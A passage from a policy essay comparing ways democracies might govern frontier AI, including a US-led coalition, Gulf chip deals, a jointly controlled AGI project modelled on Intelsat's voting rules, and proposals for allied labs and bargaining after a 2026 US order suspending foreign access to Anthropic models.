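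Someone would still have to judge whether a member had turned authoritarian. Suppose a member's government used AI to list its critics and told its allies that it was looking for terrorists. The evidence would probably be secret. Letting each state judge itself would fail, because no government would find itself guilty. A vote of the other members would be better, but they might depend on the accused for intelligence or chip-making equipment. An independent panel would have fewer conflicts of interest, but it would need the right to inspect intelligence agencies, which few governments would grant willingly. The coalition would also want to stay as large as possible, so its members might tolerate a good deal of abuse rather than push a useful ally towards China. Existing international organisations that require their members to be democracies have already faced this temptation.

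The effects of expulsion would depend on the member. A country that buys all its chips abroad would soon fall behind, although the new regime could keep using the chips the country already had. Expelling the Netherlands would be far more awkward, because the coalition would lose its only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines. If the violator were the United States, the remaining members could refuse to sell it chipmaking machines and memory, but they would immediately lose access to most of the best models. American developers could keep using their existing chips, which make up most of the world's AI compute.

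Amodei's own reasoning makes this last case look worse. In the January essay he argues that better cyberdefences or drones of its own would protect a country from an AI-powered autocracy only if that country had comparably powerful AI. If American companies had the only such AI in the coalition, its other members would have no adequate defence against an American government that turned on them. Success against China would also leave fewer countries outside the coalition able to act as a counterweight.

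His main answer is a set of checks within the United States. In the June essay, he calls for courts or a legal review panel to have an off switch for autonomous weapons, and argues that governments and companies must each be able to check the other. These measures could help, but a country building alone could adopt them too. The coalition adds some pressure from suppliers and a common standard that American judges, legislators and voters could point to. This may help if democracy erodes slowly and courts still function, but it would do much less against a president who was already ignoring the courts.

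Critics on the left consider the danger real. A writer in Current Affairs objects that Amodei is handing a terrible power to an American military under a president who had just invaded another country. Amodei would presumably repeat his argument from the January essay that he sees no way to defeat autocracies except by arming democracies, carefully and within limits. The disagreement is largely about which danger is greater. Someone who thinks China is likely to win otherwise, and that American institutions will probably hold, has good reason to accept the coalition, but anyone who doubts those institutions should want allies to have a veto before the United States gains such a large lead.

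### The Gulf partnerships

The United States already shares advanced AI hardware with governments that have never been democratic. In May 2025 President Trump and the president of the United Arab Emirates, Mohamed bin Zayed, announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. The Emirati company G42 would build it, and American companies would operate data centres there. The campus includes Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt project for OpenAI, with the first 200 megawatts planned for 2026. In the same week Nvidia agreed to sell 18,000 of its most advanced chips to Humain, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, and several hundred thousand more over five years. That November the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each if they met security and reporting requirements.

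The Abu Dhabi plans are large compared with what most democratic allies have. For rough estimates, Aschenbrenner assumes one kilowatt of power per H100-equivalent. At that rate, the first 200 megawatts could run about 200,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice as many as were in the other G7 countries' known clusters in October 2025. The full campus could run about five million, or 29% of Stanford's estimate of the current world total. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so the true capacity could be higher. But the campus may never reach its full size, and the known clusters are only part of what the G7 countries own.

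The Trump administration defended these deals mainly as a way to beat China. David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI at the time, argued that the Gulf states would buy from Huawei if the United States turned them away. He also thought smuggling would be easy to detect, because the chips sit in racks that weigh about two tons and inspectors can count them. The Emirates promised to tighten their rules against diverting American technology, and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates.

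Counting racks is a reasonable way to check that the chips haven't gone to China, but it doesn't stop the host government from seizing the building or using the chips for surveillance. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that American developers should build their clusters at home and not in "dictatorships that offer easy money". Amodei takes a milder view in the January essay. Without naming the Gulf states, he warns that undemocratic governments could seize large data centres in their countries and use the AI for their own ends. He considers this a lesser risk than China because such countries can run frontier models but can't develop better ones. He also accepts that these sites might help democracies compete if companies from democratic countries control them, but on balance he recommends caution about very large ones.

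American policy doesn't require a partner to be a democracy. In January 2026 the Emirates and Qatar joined Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains that Japan and South Korea had signed a month earlier. Amodei would also admit countries that aren't natural allies, but only after they adopted safeguards against repression. The Gulf states got their chips without meeting that condition, and other governments have surely noticed. A ruler who can get advanced chips by paying for them and promising to keep them from China has little reason to accept limits on surveillance at home.

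The Gulf deals have one advantage over arrangements with democratic allies. American officials knew from the start that they were dealing with autocracies, so they asked for American operators, security checks and regular reports. Amodei's coalition would share chips freely among members that trust one another. If one member later turned authoritarian, its new government might face fewer restrictions on its chips than the Emirates do now.

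## The case for one AI project under joint control

Members of Amodei's coalition would share chips and safety rules, but American companies and the American government would still decide what to build. Joint control would give the allies a vote on that decision.

### A network of labs

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio made an early proposal in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023). He argued that if one democratic country controlled the most advanced AI and "a significant and unusual political event" crippled its democracy, this could endanger all of humanity. To avoid this, he proposed a network of independent non-profit research labs spread across several democracies and funded mostly by governments. An umbrella organisation would set their safety standards, perhaps pool some of their computing power, and forbid them to use AI for military or economic dominance.

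In *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, Bengio calls the network a "plan B" in case regulation fails. The labs' only task would be to build AI that can defend people against "rogue" AI, meaning powerful AI that pursues harmful goals, whether or not a person gave it them. The labs would share their research with one another but keep much of it secret from the public.

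The network is meant to have no single point of failure. If one member stopped being a democracy, the others would still have AI of comparable power and could keep that member in check. But the labs can keep pace with each other only by sharing their progress, so the new regime would already have everything the other labs had shared. A government that had overpowered its courts could also seize a non-profit lab in its territory. The network would therefore protect people in other countries better than the citizens of the country that had turned authoritarian. It would also have to keep up with commercial developers, which would be very expensive.

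### Why the first project might rule the world

Will MacAskill and his colleagues at Forethought prefer a single project that several governments control together, partly because the first project to build AGI might become a world government without anyone planning it. Its developers would have to decide whose instructions the AGI follows when its written principles are unclear, and the obvious answer is the project's governing board. If AGI then led quickly to superintelligence, the project could gain a decisive strategic advantage. The board could then choose whether to give power back to other governments.

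Forethought doesn't claim that this will happen. Whether it does depends on how fast the intelligence explosion is, how long it lasts, and whether the project needs outside help to continue. But if it is a serious possibility, the design of the board matters a lot, and a board should not answer to one president. If several governments share control, the others can oppose one that becomes authoritarian.

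A joint project would also weaken an outside check. If one country builds AGI alone, other countries can threaten war or withhold chip-making equipment until it shares the weights. A coalition that contains the whole chip supply chain has less to fear from such threats. Including allies therefore makes the project more powerful relative to everyone else, and its internal rules have to make up for the lost outside pressure.

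Forethought would limit control to democracies, partly because the United States would probably refuse a global vote. It also argues that most of the gain in representation comes from the first step away from dictatorship. Replacing a dictator with a government that represents 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while going from several hundred million to all eight billion multiplies it by only ten or twenty. This measure is crude, and people in excluded countries could fairly reply that they would still have no vote.

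Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. The figure was only 31% in the countries most likely to join the project, but these are the countries that are supposed to guard against autocracy.

### How Intelsat worked

Forethought's model for a joint project is Intelsat, which ran a satellite network. The United States could have built the network alone, since it had the technology and plenty of willing investors. According to Forethought, U.S. allies put no substantial pressure on it to share. President Kennedy's administration wanted to achieve a quick success in the space race, gain influence in developing countries, and prevent a private monopoly by the telephone company AT&T, whose system would mainly have served rich countries. In 1962 Congress created a private company,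 the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), to represent the United States in a global system.

American officials first considered a separate deal with each country. Joseph Pelton, who worked for both Comsat and Intelsat, recalls in *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry* (2025) that the Europeans formed a bloc and insisted on an international organisation. The United States brought Canada, Japan and Australia into the talks to balance the Europeans. Fifteen countries signed the first agreement on 20 August 1964, according to Satellite Today's *SSPI Timeline* (2010).

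Each country's votes depended on how much it was likely to use the satellites. The founding treaty, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave the United States 61% of the votes, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. Forethought puts the American share at 60.1%, probably because someone swapped two digits. New members would dilute everyone's share, but the treaty capped their combined share at 17%, so the American share could not fall below about 50.6% (0.83 × 61%).

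The members had to try for unanimity, and they usually achieved it. When they didn't, a simple majority settled ordinary matters, so the American vote was enough. Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, needed the American vote plus another 12.5 percentage points. If the members hadn't agreed on certain urgent matters within 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points, exactly the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. The Europeans could therefore delay such a decision but couldn't block it if those three countries sided with the United States.

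Pelton describes an early test of these rules. NASA wanted a modified satellite quickly to communicate with ships supporting its crewed flights. The Swiss representative, Reinhold Steiner, objected that this would delay a much larger satellite that many more European countries could use. The allies had a real chance to argue, but the United States still got what it wanted when the committee approved NASA's satellite after a heated discussion.

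Intelsat was a great commercial success for about 20 years. Its first satellite, launched in April 1965, could carry 240 telephone calls at once, more than all the world's undersea telephone cables at the time. By 1982 the network had more than 25,000 circuits. The yearly charge for a circuit fell from $64,000 to about $10,000 by the early 1980s, despite high inflation.

The allies accepted American dominance partly because they expected it to be temporary. The 1964 treaty required the members to negotiate permanent terms, with a target date of 1 January 1970. The interim terms stayed in force until the new ones took effect in February 1973, three years late. The delay suited the United States, which had tried to keep the interim terms for as long as possible.

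The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) set permanent terms that sharply reduced American power and ended the United States' guaranteed veto. No board member could cast more than 40% of the votes. An important decision needed either two-thirds of the votes, from at least four members, or the support of all but three members, regardless of how many votes they had. The United States could block the first route by itself, but it needed three other members to block the second.

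Forethought would also start with interim terms. Under its draft treaty, permanent terms would follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Intelsat began with interim terms too, but this may be the part of its design that transfers worst to AGI. In 1964, everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the allies knew they would bargain from a stronger position later. An AGI project could make its leading member far stronger before the members settle the permanent terms. Forethought accepts that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if it expects its dominance to grow. Allies would be much safer with permanent terms that took effect before AGI.

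Intelsat is also weak evidence about what a joint project would do if a member turned authoritarian. Its founders included Spain and Portugal, which were dictatorships at the time. A member could lose its rights for failing to pay its share of the costs, but the treaty had no penalty for abolishing elections. The lack of one did little harm, because the satellites mostly carried commercial traffic and the armed forces built their own. Civilian and military uses of AGI would be harder to separate, since the same model might be used to run a call centre and to plan a war.

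Intelsat also lost the support of its leading member. The American government began encouraging private competitors in the mid-1980s, according to GAO's *Telecommunications* (2004), a report by the US Congress's audit office. Intelsat became a private company in 2001. A monopoly on AGI would similarly depend on the United States continuing to stop its own companies from competing with it.

### Would a coalition resist an autocrat?

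Forethought gives two reasons to expect a coalition of democracies to stay democratic. First, each member fears that another will dominate it, so each will demand checks on the others before it joins. Second, few leaders of democracies want to be autocrats, so the median leader is much less likely to want autocracy than a leader picked at random.

Intelsat partly supports the first reason. Fear of a dominant partner makes countries ask for checks, but they get strong ones only if they have something to bargain with. The Europeans worried about American dominance, and they won special majorities and a promise to renegotiate. But they had considered building a rival system and realised they lacked the technology, so they settled for rules that left the United States in charge.

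To illustrate the argument about the median leader, suppose that nine leaders each have an independent 10% chance of wanting to rule as an autocrat. If each has one vote, a majority of at least five must want it, and the chance of that is about 1 in 1,100. If one leader controls the project alone, the chance is 1 in 10. Assuming independence again overstates the benefit, but the coalition would still be considerably safer.

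The calculation assumes equal votes, but Forethought's rules give the United States 52% of them, so the American president is always the median voter on ordinary decisions. The chance that an aspiring autocrat controls those decisions is back to 1 in 10. A major decision also needs the support of at least five of the other eight founders, so the chance that aspiring autocrats could push one through by themselves is about 1 in 23,000. The median-leader argument therefore works only for major decisions.

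Joint control would probably protect countries from one another better than it protects citizens from their own governments. A leader who hopes to dominate their own country has no reason to help an American president dominate the world, so even a coalition with several aspiring autocrats might resist such an attempt. But those autocrats could all gain from looser limits on using AI at home, and each could agree to ignore what the others did to their own critics.

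### The voting rules

Votes would follow shares in the project. The United States would hold 52%, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that don't attack members or train frontier models without permission. Half of this would be split equally between those countries and half by population. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages, but only countries would get votes.

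The United States would therefore have 52% of the votes only if every share carried a vote. Any shares that companies buy would carry no votes, so everyone else's votes would count for more. It is also unclear whether the 10% for countries in good standing would carry votes. The table gives the American share of the votes in four cases, treating each percent of the shares as one point.

| Shares that carry votes | Points | American share of votes |
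|---|---|---|
| All shares | 100 | 52% |
| Founders' shares and all those for sale | 90 | 58% |
| Founders' shares and those for countries in good standing | 77 | 67.5% |
| Founders' shares only | 67 | 78% |

Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes, and the United States would reach that alone if 78 points or fewer carried votes. This could easily happen, because large technology companies have more money to invest than most governments. The only remaining check on the United States would then be the rule that six of the nine founders must also agree.

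Forethought's main proposal includes that rule, but its draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes. The omission is probably an oversight, since the draft is supposed to spell out the same plan. But if governments signed the draft as written and companies bought most of the shares for sale, the United States could make every major decision alone, including when to deploy a model, whether to release its weights, and whether to amend the treaty. Anyone who develops the plan further should put the founder rule in the treaty.

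Critics of the plan are right that the nine founders, with 67% of the votes, could pass any major decision without consulting anyone else. But they are wrong that the Five Eyes countries alone would hold 67% and could therefore decide everything. If the eight founders other than the US had equal shares, the Five Eyes would have 59.5%. They would also be one founder short of the six that the main proposal requires. Forethought itself calls the choice of founders unjust to most of the world's people, but thinks it may be the only feasible one.

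The list of major decisions is quite broad, including which company builds the AGI and limits on the principles the AI follows. Those limits should prevent the AI from being loyal to any one country or person, which would be a valuable safeguard against a coup. But the list leaves out the appointment of the project's managers and the budget, even though allies had a say in Intelsat's budget. An American president could therefore use an ordinary vote to put loyal people in charge or cut spending on safety research.

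Enforcing the treaty also counts as a major decision, so the United States could veto any action against itself. A founder that turned authoritarian would keep its votes, because the draft has no procedure for expelling a member. Forethought's main proposal relies on split weights and kill switches for such an emergency, but the draft treaty mentions neither.

Intelsat's 1971 agreement offers some ways to improve the rules. Its board appointed the director, but an assembly with one vote per country had to confirm the choice. The chairman settled disagreements on the board about whether a question was important enough to need more than a simple majority, but two-thirds of the board, with one vote per member, could overrule the chairman. Forethought doesn't explain who would settle such a dispute. If a simple majority settled it, the United States could call almost any decision ordinary and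 then make it alone.

### Would the United States agree?

Forethought gives the United States so much power because it doubts that Americans would accept less. Its plan, described in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), tries to get most of the benefits of joint control by giving allies real influence over only a few decisions. This makes the plan easier for an American president to accept and should reduce bureaucracy. But each concession that makes the plan more attractive to Washington also leaves the allies less protected from the US government.

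In return, the United States would get allied money and talent, and priority access to advanced chips. Some Americans who would refuse to work for a purely national project might also join a joint one. The money could matter a great deal, because Forethought wants training runs perhaps three to ten times bigger than companies would otherwise attempt. It expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade.

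Allies could also threaten to withhold chips or chip-making machines, ban their citizens from working on American projects, or close their markets to American AI. MacAskill, who wrote the proposal, accepts that many of these threats look unlikely today, but he thinks governments would behave very differently if they believed that superintelligence was close and that they might lose all their power to whoever built it. The threats might not need to be very credible, because the plan requires so little of the United States.

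Whether the United States would agree to a joint project therefore depends largely on what its leaders expect from AI. If they think it will matter about as much as electricity, the main attraction is sharing costs, and they may decide that private investors can pay instead. If they expect an intelligence explosion, they might accept more limits in exchange for a secure supply of chips and less opposition from allies, but they would also understand how much they could gain by winning alone. MacAskill thinks a joint project is more likely if American leaders expect an intelligence explosion, but that they probably won't expect one.

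There are good reasons to doubt that the United States would join now. In the 1960s its government controlled all the country's rockets and had paid for much of the research on satellites. Today, by contrast, private companies own almost all of the AI chips, and under the plan they would need the project's approval to train frontier models. Kennedy wanted to impress developing countries by sharing a new technology, whereas the Trump administration mainly wants to sell them AI. The US government would also have to accept foreign kill switches in data centres on American soil.

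MacAskill tentatively thinks a joint project is the best feasible way to govern the transition to superintelligence, but he has serious doubts. The arrangement would be very unusual, and a bureaucratic project might fall behind its competitors or make careless mistakes that let AI escape human control. Intelsat's history gives some support to the worry about falling behind. Intelsat moved quickly at first, but GAO reports that by the 1990s Intelsat's own decision-makers found its process too cumbersome to keep up with the market. An AGI project that gave its members more equal power might well be slower too.

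Like Hadshar and Davidson, MacAskill worries that one project would concentrate more power than several well-regulated companies would. He has become more hesitant since he first wrote the proposal, because he now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion would be fairly mild and that companies would solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. Both would weaken the case for a monopoly. Forethought doesn't currently plan to develop the proposal further, but MacAskill still wants a detailed plan ready in case a crisis suddenly makes governments interested.

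The allies would probably do best under this plan if they formed a coalition before negotiating with the United States. Forethought suggests that a small group of democracies do this, as the Europeans did over Intelsat. The Europeans had no satellite technology that the Americans needed, but today's allies provide essential parts of the chip supply chain, so they could reasonably hold out for better terms, starting with a treaty that includes the founder rule.

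## The case for allies building or bargaining without relying on the United States

Allies could build their own frontier models without waiting for the United States to offer them joint control. They could also use what they already have, mainly chip supplies and sites for data centres, to bargain for access to American models. Both options became more pressing in June 2026, when the US government cut its allies off from the best American models for more than two weeks.

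### The order of 12 June

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most capable models. Mythos 5 was especially good at finding flaws in software, and Fable 5 was a version of it with safeguards for public use. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including its own foreign staff. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

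An official told Axios' *Scoop* that the government acted after another company claimed to have "jailbroken" Mythos, that is, found a way around its safeguards. The official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted them to use a transparent legal process.

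Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that some observers suspected the order was meant to punish Anthropic, which had tried to stop the Pentagon from using its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, found it absurd that the administration wanted to sell advanced chips to China while banning Britain from using the best American models.

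The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in Evian, France, three days later. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset" about the difference in treatment. President Emmanuel Macron of France thought it good that American officials recognised the danger of frontier models, but called their reaction "strictly nationalist", WOKV reports. Diplomats quoted in Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) said the leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models.

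On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies. It lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that the European Union had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos, then lost it within days of receiving an offer.

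This episode shows that the United States is an unreliable supplier, but it isn't by itself an authoritarian turn. An elected government used its export powers, the company criticised it publicly, and the government reversed its decision after 18 days. However, a letter that gave no details of the threat was enough to cut off every ally within about a day. An authoritarian president would inherit the same powers and could send another letter to punish allies for criticising a rigged election.

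### Dependency or weakness

Abecassis and colleagues had warned about this seven months earlier. They argue that countries without frontier models must either depend on American or Chinese AI, whose suppliers can exploit them, or go without it and fall behind in industry, science and defence. The table summarises the four ways to avoid this choice that their memo compares.

| Strategy | How close to the frontier | Independence | Cost |
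|---|---|---|---|
| Buy access to closed models | Several months behind | Weak, because the supplier can end access | Low at first |
| Use open models, whose weights anyone can download | More than six months behind | Partial | Low |
| Support a national AI company | Behind | Partial, since it may need foreign owners | High for each country |
| Build models together | At or near the frontier, if members pool enough resources | Strong | Shared |

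The comparison favours the joint project because the table describes the other three options as they are now, but the project as its supporters hope it will be. Elsewhere, the memo says that some open models nearly match closed ones in certain capabilities after only three months. If that continued, downloading them would be a cheap way to become more independent. Abecassis and colleagues doubt that it will, because security agencies will probably press companies not to release the weights of more dangerous models.

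The case for building together rests on pooling compute, talent and data. Training a model costs the same however many countries share it, so splitting that cost saves a lot of money. Each country's cost of running the model still depends on how much its people use it. Members could also split the cost of expert-labeled training data, which is often the hardest kind to get.

The talent argument is weaker than it looks. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but this includes people who left those countries long ago and now work for American companies. Citations also measure academic influence, not the recent experience training very large models that a frontier project's engineers need. High pay and an appealing mission might bring some emigrants home, but the project can't count on most of the 87.

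### Half a trillion dollars

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks a serious attempt would cost about $500 billion over four years. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) breaks this down roughly as follows.

| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, with data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to reduce opposition at home, such as cheaper electricity | $80 billion |
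| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying parts of existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Renting compute and taking over public supercomputers at the start | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid connections | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign AI coding agents | $3 billion |

Abecassis and colleagues give much smaller figures, projecting that by 2028 the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the leading computing cluster $20.6 billion. These figures cover one run and one cluster, whereas Leicht includes everything a developer needs for four years. A developer uses far more compute than its final training run requires, because it also runs experiments and uses its own AI agents to write code.

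This explains only part of the gap. On the memo's figures, building a new leading cluster every year from 2025 to 2028 would cost about $40 billion, roughly a seventh of what Leicht allows for chips and data centres. Most of the remaining difference comes from strategy. Abecassis and colleagues don't think the project needs to match American spending at first. They hope better methods will make up for fewer chips, and point out that the Chinese company DeepSeek and France's Mistral came fairly close to the frontier for less money. Leicht thinks relying on new methods is unlikely to succeed, and expects American companies with more compute to find them first. The $500 billion plan therefore copies the approach that already works, with about as much compute as one major American developer plans to add.

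Leicht's estimate is probably more accurate for a project meant to stay at the frontier. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent one cluster from xAI, so the $20.6 billion in the memo would cover that rent for only about 16 months. The European hardware that the memo relies on, Jupiter and the five gigafactories, would provide about 524,000 chips, roughly a sixth of what Leicht thinks the project needs. But Leicht isn't a chip specialist and warns that the numbers could be off by a lot.

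Abecassis and colleagues also disagree with Leicht about whether a project that fell short would be worth having. They think it would still produce useful data, infrastructure and trained staff. Leicht thinks a "fast follower", which stays a few months behind the frontier, would be a pointless response to an American lockout, because if the United States hid its best models, a follower couldn't study and copy them, and if it didn't, allies could buy access.

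This seems too strict. A country with its own model a few months behind Fable 5 would have lost much less in June, and its hospitals and ministries could keep running that model even if the American government turned hostile. The model would offer little defence against superintelligence, though.

### Why Leicht doubts it will happen

Leicht thinks the main obstacle is political. The other large democracies could afford $500 billion between them, but finance ministries would have to borrow for a project that might fail and has no clear way to earn the money back. Leicht told 80,000 Hours on 19 June that waiting six months would add at least $100 billion, because chips would be harder to buy and American companies would be further ahead. By that estimate, the price had reached about $600 billion by December 2026. If governments took another six months to approve that sum, they might then need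 close to $1 trillion.

The best coalition would include the European Union, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan and South Korea would join, because they depend on the United States for security and still hope for good deals of their own. The US government could also persuade members to leave by offering them data centres or exemptions from export controls. To prevent this, Leicht would have members commit most of their money at the start, with no way to get it back.

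That rule would make the coalition more stable, but if a member turned authoritarian, the new regime would keep its stake in the project, while any democratic members who left would lose their money. Leicht proposes spreading the project over several cities, partly so that no single country hosts all of it. This would also limit what one regime could seize, although a regime might need only the copy of the weights held in its own city.

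Even a united coalition would need American chips, and at first American coding agents too. Leicht doesn't expect the US government to treat Europe as generously as it treats China. One argument for selling chips to China is that a ban would push it to develop its own, but Europe has no comparable chip industry. The US could also impose tariffs or stop sharing intelligence, which would be especially serious for Europe during the war in Ukraine.

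Leicht's answer is a "coercion shield", in which the members would restrict their supplies of lithography machines, materials and perhaps memory if the United States stopped selling chips to the project. This would hurt Nvidia, which would have a strong reason to lobby the White House on the project's behalf. Leicht also thinks that American officials might not take the project seriously enough to stop it before it had its chips. This is plausible, but spending hundreds of billions of dollars on that assumption would be risky.

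For now, Leicht would rather allies specialise in what they do well and trade with American developers. Leicht's earlier essay, *Import Imperatives*, sets out how countries could import frontier AI instead of building it. Leicht would support the $500 billion project if the United States blocked such arrangements and politicians really wanted to build.

### Trading for access

Tom Davidson of Forethought also advises middle powers not to build frontier models, because he thinks they would struggle to catch up. He recommends bargaining instead, since the United States needs their help against China. They would keep supplying chips and diplomatic support, and in return demand the same commercial access as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces. They could also build data centres for American developers and, once those developers go public, buy large stakes in exchange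 for guaranteed access.

Davidson thinks access alone might be enough to keep these countries economically important. AI is most valuable when combined with factories, skilled workers and business relationships, and most of those are outside the United States. If AI companies also have to compete on price, much of the gain should go to their customers. This is a reasonable hope while several companies sell similar models, but it would fail if one company pulled far ahead or the US government restricted sales.

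He also has a political reason to keep middle powers strong. If the United States dominates the world and its political system fails, the failure is global. He thinks many middle-power democracies look sturdier than the American one, and that they would have an interest in helping American democracy survive. But he accepts that spreading power could make wars more likely, encourage reckless competition and make it harder to stop the spread of biological weapons.

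In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht suggests that a country offer a developer about a gigawatt of data-centre capacity, ready within one to two years, in return for a promise to release models there whenever it releases them in the United States. The capacity would have to be ready quickly for the offer to be attractive. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime, and finds that speed matters more than energy prices or tax breaks.

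Leicht prefers contracts with companies to agreements with the US government, because the government can bring unrelated disputes into the talks. In December 2025, for example, American negotiators raised food safety standards in talks over a technology agreement with Britain that was meant to include data centres. A company with valuable data centres abroad would also have a reason to lobby for the countries that host them. These contracts would offer useful protection against a careless rule or a trade dispute. They would offer much less against an authoritarian president, because a company may have to obey an order it strongly opposes, as Anthropic did with the June order.

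Leicht called the Fable shutdown "a red herring" for this kind of deal, because Americans had lost access too. The shutdown would not technically have broken a promise of equal treatment. But the order applied only to foreigners, and a week after the interview the government released Mythos 5 only to Americans. Leicht had already accepted that data centres would not be enough to get allies access to models released only to trusted organisations. Allies would also have to meet American security standards and show that their companies had no worrying ties to China.

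### The threat to turn to China

A country that demands access to frontier AI needs an alternative in case the United States refuses. Davidson's alternative is for middle powers to threaten to sell their chips and chip-making equipment to China instead. He admits that this is far outside normal political debate today, but expects attitudes to change as governments realise how much AI matters to their security.

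American officials would have good reason to take the threat seriously. China's main weakness in AI is its shortage of advanced chips, which allied supplies would help it overcome. The export controls that Amodei wants a coalition to enforce would also collapse if the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea changed sides.

But carrying out the threat would badly hurt the allies. The United States could respond by withdrawing the military protection that several of them depend on. China would also need years to build factories around new lithography machines, though it could use finished chips and memory much sooner. In the meantime, Chinese developers would have far less compute than American ones, so the allies would probably be trading access to the best AI for access to weaker AI.

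Turning to China would also be a strange way for democracies to protect themselves from authoritarian power. While the United States is still a democracy, they would be choosing to depend on an authoritarian state now to avoid the risk of depending on one later. They would be giving the Chinese government more chips for its army and its surveillance of Chinese citizens. That government could cut them off as suddenly as the United States did in June, and no independent court, free press or election would pressure it to reverse the decision.

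A less drastic option is for a country to download an open Chinese model and run it on its own computers, where nobody can switch it off from abroad. The country would still have to check the model for hidden flaws and would depend on Chinese companies for later versions. This would be a sensible backup for ordinary services, but it would give the country little bargaining power with the United States, which would lose only some sales.

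A better first step would be to threaten to withhold supplies without redirecting them to China, which would put pressure on American developers without directly strengthening another authoritarian state. The threat would also be more believable if the allies asked for something modest, as in Leicht's plan, where they mainly want the United States to keep selling them chips. Davidson's demand for comparable military access is much larger, so the allies would have to be willing to accept much greater losses.

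If the United States had already turned authoritarian, the moral objection to dealing with China would be weaker, because the allies would face two authoritarian powers. Playing one against the other might be their best remaining option, but by then they might have much less to bargain with.

### Why the leverage shrinks

Suppose American computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with chip sales. If all chip deliveries stopped for a year, the United States would have only 40% of the compute it would otherwise have had (1 ÷ 2.5), and if they stopped for a month, it would have about 93%. In Forethought's scenario of an intelligence explosion, algorithms would become 2.6 times more efficient in that month, which would far outweigh the missing chips.

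A refusal to sell would therefore do the most damage if it began at least a year before the crisis. A Dutch refusal to sell lithography machines would also take time to work, because TSMC could keep making chips for Nvidia with the machines it already has. A halt in sales of South Korean memory or Taiwanese chips would work much faster, but Taiwan is perhaps the least likely supplier to refuse, because it relies on the United States to help deter a Chinese invasion.

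Davidson expects the American economic and military lead to keep growing, so he wants allies to press their demands early. He would try to make any agreement last by using kill switches and AI built to refuse to attack allies. But allies' threats are strongest before most of their politicians think they need them. Few voters would accept a trade war over a technology they can still buy, and the American government can keep those voters content by supplying it until a refusal by allies no longer matters.

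### What middle powers have started

Since June, middle powers have mostly chosen small joint projects and statements. The United States offered them an alternative on 25 June, when it expanded the Pax Silica group (Combs, 2026, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*). In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory tests of frontier AI and perhaps an international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). In November, Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden joined France in setting up an AI defence centre, which will share good practice and try to anticipate advances in AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden join France*).

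The closest thing to a joint AI developer is the European Future AI Initiative, or EFAI. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission on 2 December, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). It will be a non-profit research lab that uses public computing time and €800 million in private commitments over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027.

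By Leicht's standards, EFAI is far too small to compete at the frontier. Its initial funding is well under 1% of the $500 billion estimate. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written summary, says the lab will get 100 million hours of chip time a year. If correct, that equals about 11,400 chips running constantly, compared with the 3 million in Leicht's plan. The lab's plan to study new designs, such as models of the physical world, is closer to the memo's bet on better methods. The lab could make a breakthrough, but if it publishes its work openly, American developers could apply that work with far more compute.

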